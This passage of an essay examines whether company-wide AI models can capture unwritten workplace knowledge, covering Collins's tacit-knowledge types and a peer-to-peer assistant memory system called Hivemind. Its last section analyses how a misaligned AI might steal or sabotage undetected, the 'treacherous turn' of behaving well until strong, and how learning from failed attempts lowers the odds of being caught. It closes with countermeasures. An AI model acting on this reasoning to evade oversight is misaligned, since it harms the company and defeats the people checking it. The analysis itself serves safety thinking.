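The dealer asked for $40,000, for example, but might have accepted $25,000. Nobody at the thermostat company knows, and the dealer may not know either until somebody makes an offer. In his later work, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts like this. Patel partly concedes the point. He thinks even a fully automated firm would need profits and losses to correct its plans, because a very large one could lose touch with its market.

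Unwritten know-how is harder to assess because the term covers several things. The sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, and *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) uses his scheme to work out what an AI's memory could capture.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they are busy, keep it secret or don't know who needs it. The purchasing manager's reason for refusing the dealer is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle or feeling that a screw is about to strip. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Cycling through traffic requires it as well as balance, since a cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect. At work, it includes knowing which deadlines people really mean.

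Sundaresan thinks an AI's memory can begin to approximate only the relational kind, and even then it gets only "residues", the parts of a person's reasoning that come out while they work with an assistant. He may be too strict about the collective kind. Language models have learned a good deal about what people expect of each other by reading, and an AI that saw which deadlines a company had missed without complaint might work out which ones it took seriously.

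His proposed system, Hivemind, is nearly the opposite of a central world model. Each employee's AI memory stays on their own system. Two colleagues agree once on which subjects to share, and their assistants can then query each other. If Alice has trouble with a login system, her assistant can query Bob's, which finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. Alice gets that reasoning with Bob's name attached, and nobody has to interrupt him. A central server relays the encrypted messages but cannot read them.

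At the thermostat company, the purchasing manager's assistant could have asked the engineer's assistant whether the dealer's chips needed a new safety test, but only if it had identified the question as relevant. Hivemind has no central store where an AI could notice a connection that neither person suspected, and Sundaresan acknowledges that the system can't help when neither side recognises that something is relevant.

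Sundaresan tested the system with three invented users on one computer. All nine checks passed. In one, the system matched a question about a "compound registry" to an answer that a colleague had filed under "drug-discovery". He acknowledges that he wrote the test data himself, had no real users and did not measure whether the system helped people at work. The tests are evidence that the software runs, but they don't show how much useful know-how it would catch.

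The objection that an AI misses unrecorded knowledge also applies to a human chief executive, who doesn't know what two people said in a corridor and hears only what reaches the top. In the thermostat example, the facts that would have saved $110,000 were all in writing. The engineer's distrust of the new chip wasn't written down, but an AI could have made the better decision, recommending the dealer's chips, without knowing about that distrust.

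### More meetings on the record

Dorsey replies to the objection that less and less work goes unrecorded. When people work remotely, corridor conversations become calls, which the company can record. When they work with AI, they also explain things they used to keep in their heads, because they have to tell the assistant what they want and why. For example, an engineer who asks an assistant to plan extra tests of a chip has to give some reason.

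Transcripts of recorded meetings could add 60 per cent to the text of the year's messages. If each of the 1,000 employees spends five hours a week in meetings for 50 weeks, with five people in each meeting, that makes 50,000 hours of recordings. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain 450 million words, or 600 million tokens. The increase in useful information might be even larger, since people often argue about a decision in a meeting and then write down only the result.

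But people may speak differently when they know that an AI is listening and that anyone in the company can question it later. The engineer might tell the head of product "something about this chip bothers me" in a corridor but keep quiet in a recorded meeting, where the remark could later embarrass her. Sundaresan suggests that a central system may discourage contributions by making them all visible. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the studies he cites are mixed. Among military officers, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing. In another study, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect.

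So it probably matters what employees think the record is for. If Block used its world model to find out what is blocking a team, people would have a reason to report it, but if it used the model to choose whom to lay off next, they would have a reason to write whatever made them look necessary. After a 40 per cent cut, some may suspect the model will be used for layoffs, whatever the company says.

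### Records, trials, trust and presence

The unrecorded facts at the thermostat company differ in what it would take to get them.

| What the AI doesn't know | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| Why the purchasing manager refused the dealer | A sentence in a message or in her chat with an assistant |
| What the head of product and the engineer said in the corridor | A recording, if they would still speak freely |
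| Whether the engineer is right to distrust the chip | More tests of the chip |
| The lowest price the dealer would take | An offer |
| Whether the head of the laboratory would move another team's booking | A request from somebody he trusts or owes a favour |
| That the test chamber smells slightly of burning | Somebody in the room |

Better records would easily close the first gap and might close the second. Facts that come from tests and offers, however, don't exist until the company acts. An assistant with only read access can't produce them, but an agent that can send email and order tests could. It could ask ten dealers for a price in an afternoon, though finding out whether a chip fails after two years of use would take longer, no matter how fast the AI reads.

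Trust is harder for a central AI to gain. The head of the laboratory may move a booking for a colleague who once helped him, and may tell her that the other team's project is in trouble anyway. He would be less likely to tell that to an AI that shares what it learns with everyone. People might tell more to an assistant that could keep a confidence, but then the central AI would no longer know the whole firm.

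A gas sensor could replace the person in the room, but only if somebody thought to install one. People notice things nobody asked them to look for. Dorsey and Botha seem to accept much of this. They expect people to supply intuition, cultural context, a sense of who trusts whom and "the feeling in a room". They also write that the model can't go to some of these places "yet", so they may see this division of work as temporary.

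### Would its ignorance give a misaligned AI away?

Some people hope such gaps would also protect a company from a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend. To steal money or sabotage a project without detection, an AI needs to know which manager approves payments, who would phone to check an unusual one, and which rules people ignore. If much of this is unrecorded, the AI's early attempts should fail visibly, while the damage is small and somebody can still correct it.

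Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group, support one part of this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They argue that chaos limits how well anyone, however intelligent, can predict certain systems, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. But their argument concerns prediction, and an AI that can't predict everything may still do a lot of harm before it makes a mistake that anybody notices.

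The mailbox study gives the hope some support, because the agents' social mistakes there could have exposed them quickly in a real office.

The best-known answer is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against people only once it is strong enough to succeed. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI that lacks knowledge could wait, doing its job while it learns how the office works. A company assistant is well placed to do this because employees expect it to read their files and ask them questions.

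Bostrom's answer assumes that the AI knows what it is missing and is patient enough to wait. Current models don't always meet either condition. An AI that wrongly believed a payment needed no second approval would have no reason to wait, and would get caught.

A lot then depends on how fast the AI learns from its failures. Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of catching its first attempt. If that chance stays the same, they have an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one of five attempts (1 − 0.7^5), and will almost certainly catch the AI eventually if it keeps trying. But if the AI learns enough from each attempt to halve its chance of being caught on the next, they have only a 48 per cent chance of catching it within five attempts, and no more than 49 per cent however often it tries. Something like mega-Sundar, which learns from what happens to all its copies, would be more like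 the second case.

Broad read access weakens the protection further. The records that help an assistant explain a late launch also show who approves payments and who is on holiday. This argument relies on ignorance of how the company works, and the company reduces that ignorance whenever it records a meeting to make its AI more useful.

Someone also has to be able to recognise a visible mistake. If an AI orders the wrong chips, a purchasing manager who knows the supplier may notice, but someone who sees only the AI's summary of the order probably won't. Block wants to remove the managers whose job was to know what their teams were doing, and have everyone get that information from the world model. If the information is wrong, or the AI has a reason to distort it, fewer people will have their own knowledge to check it against. Patel sees a similar problem at the top of his automated firm,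 where the AI workers have all the information and the shareholders have almost none.

A company can deliberately keep some of this protection. It could require two people to confirm large payments by phone, using details that aren't in any file the AI can read. It could also ask a few experienced employees to check parts of the AI's description of the company against what they see themselves, without telling the AI which parts. Both would take time, and the second would need people with much the same knowledge as the managers Block wants to do without.
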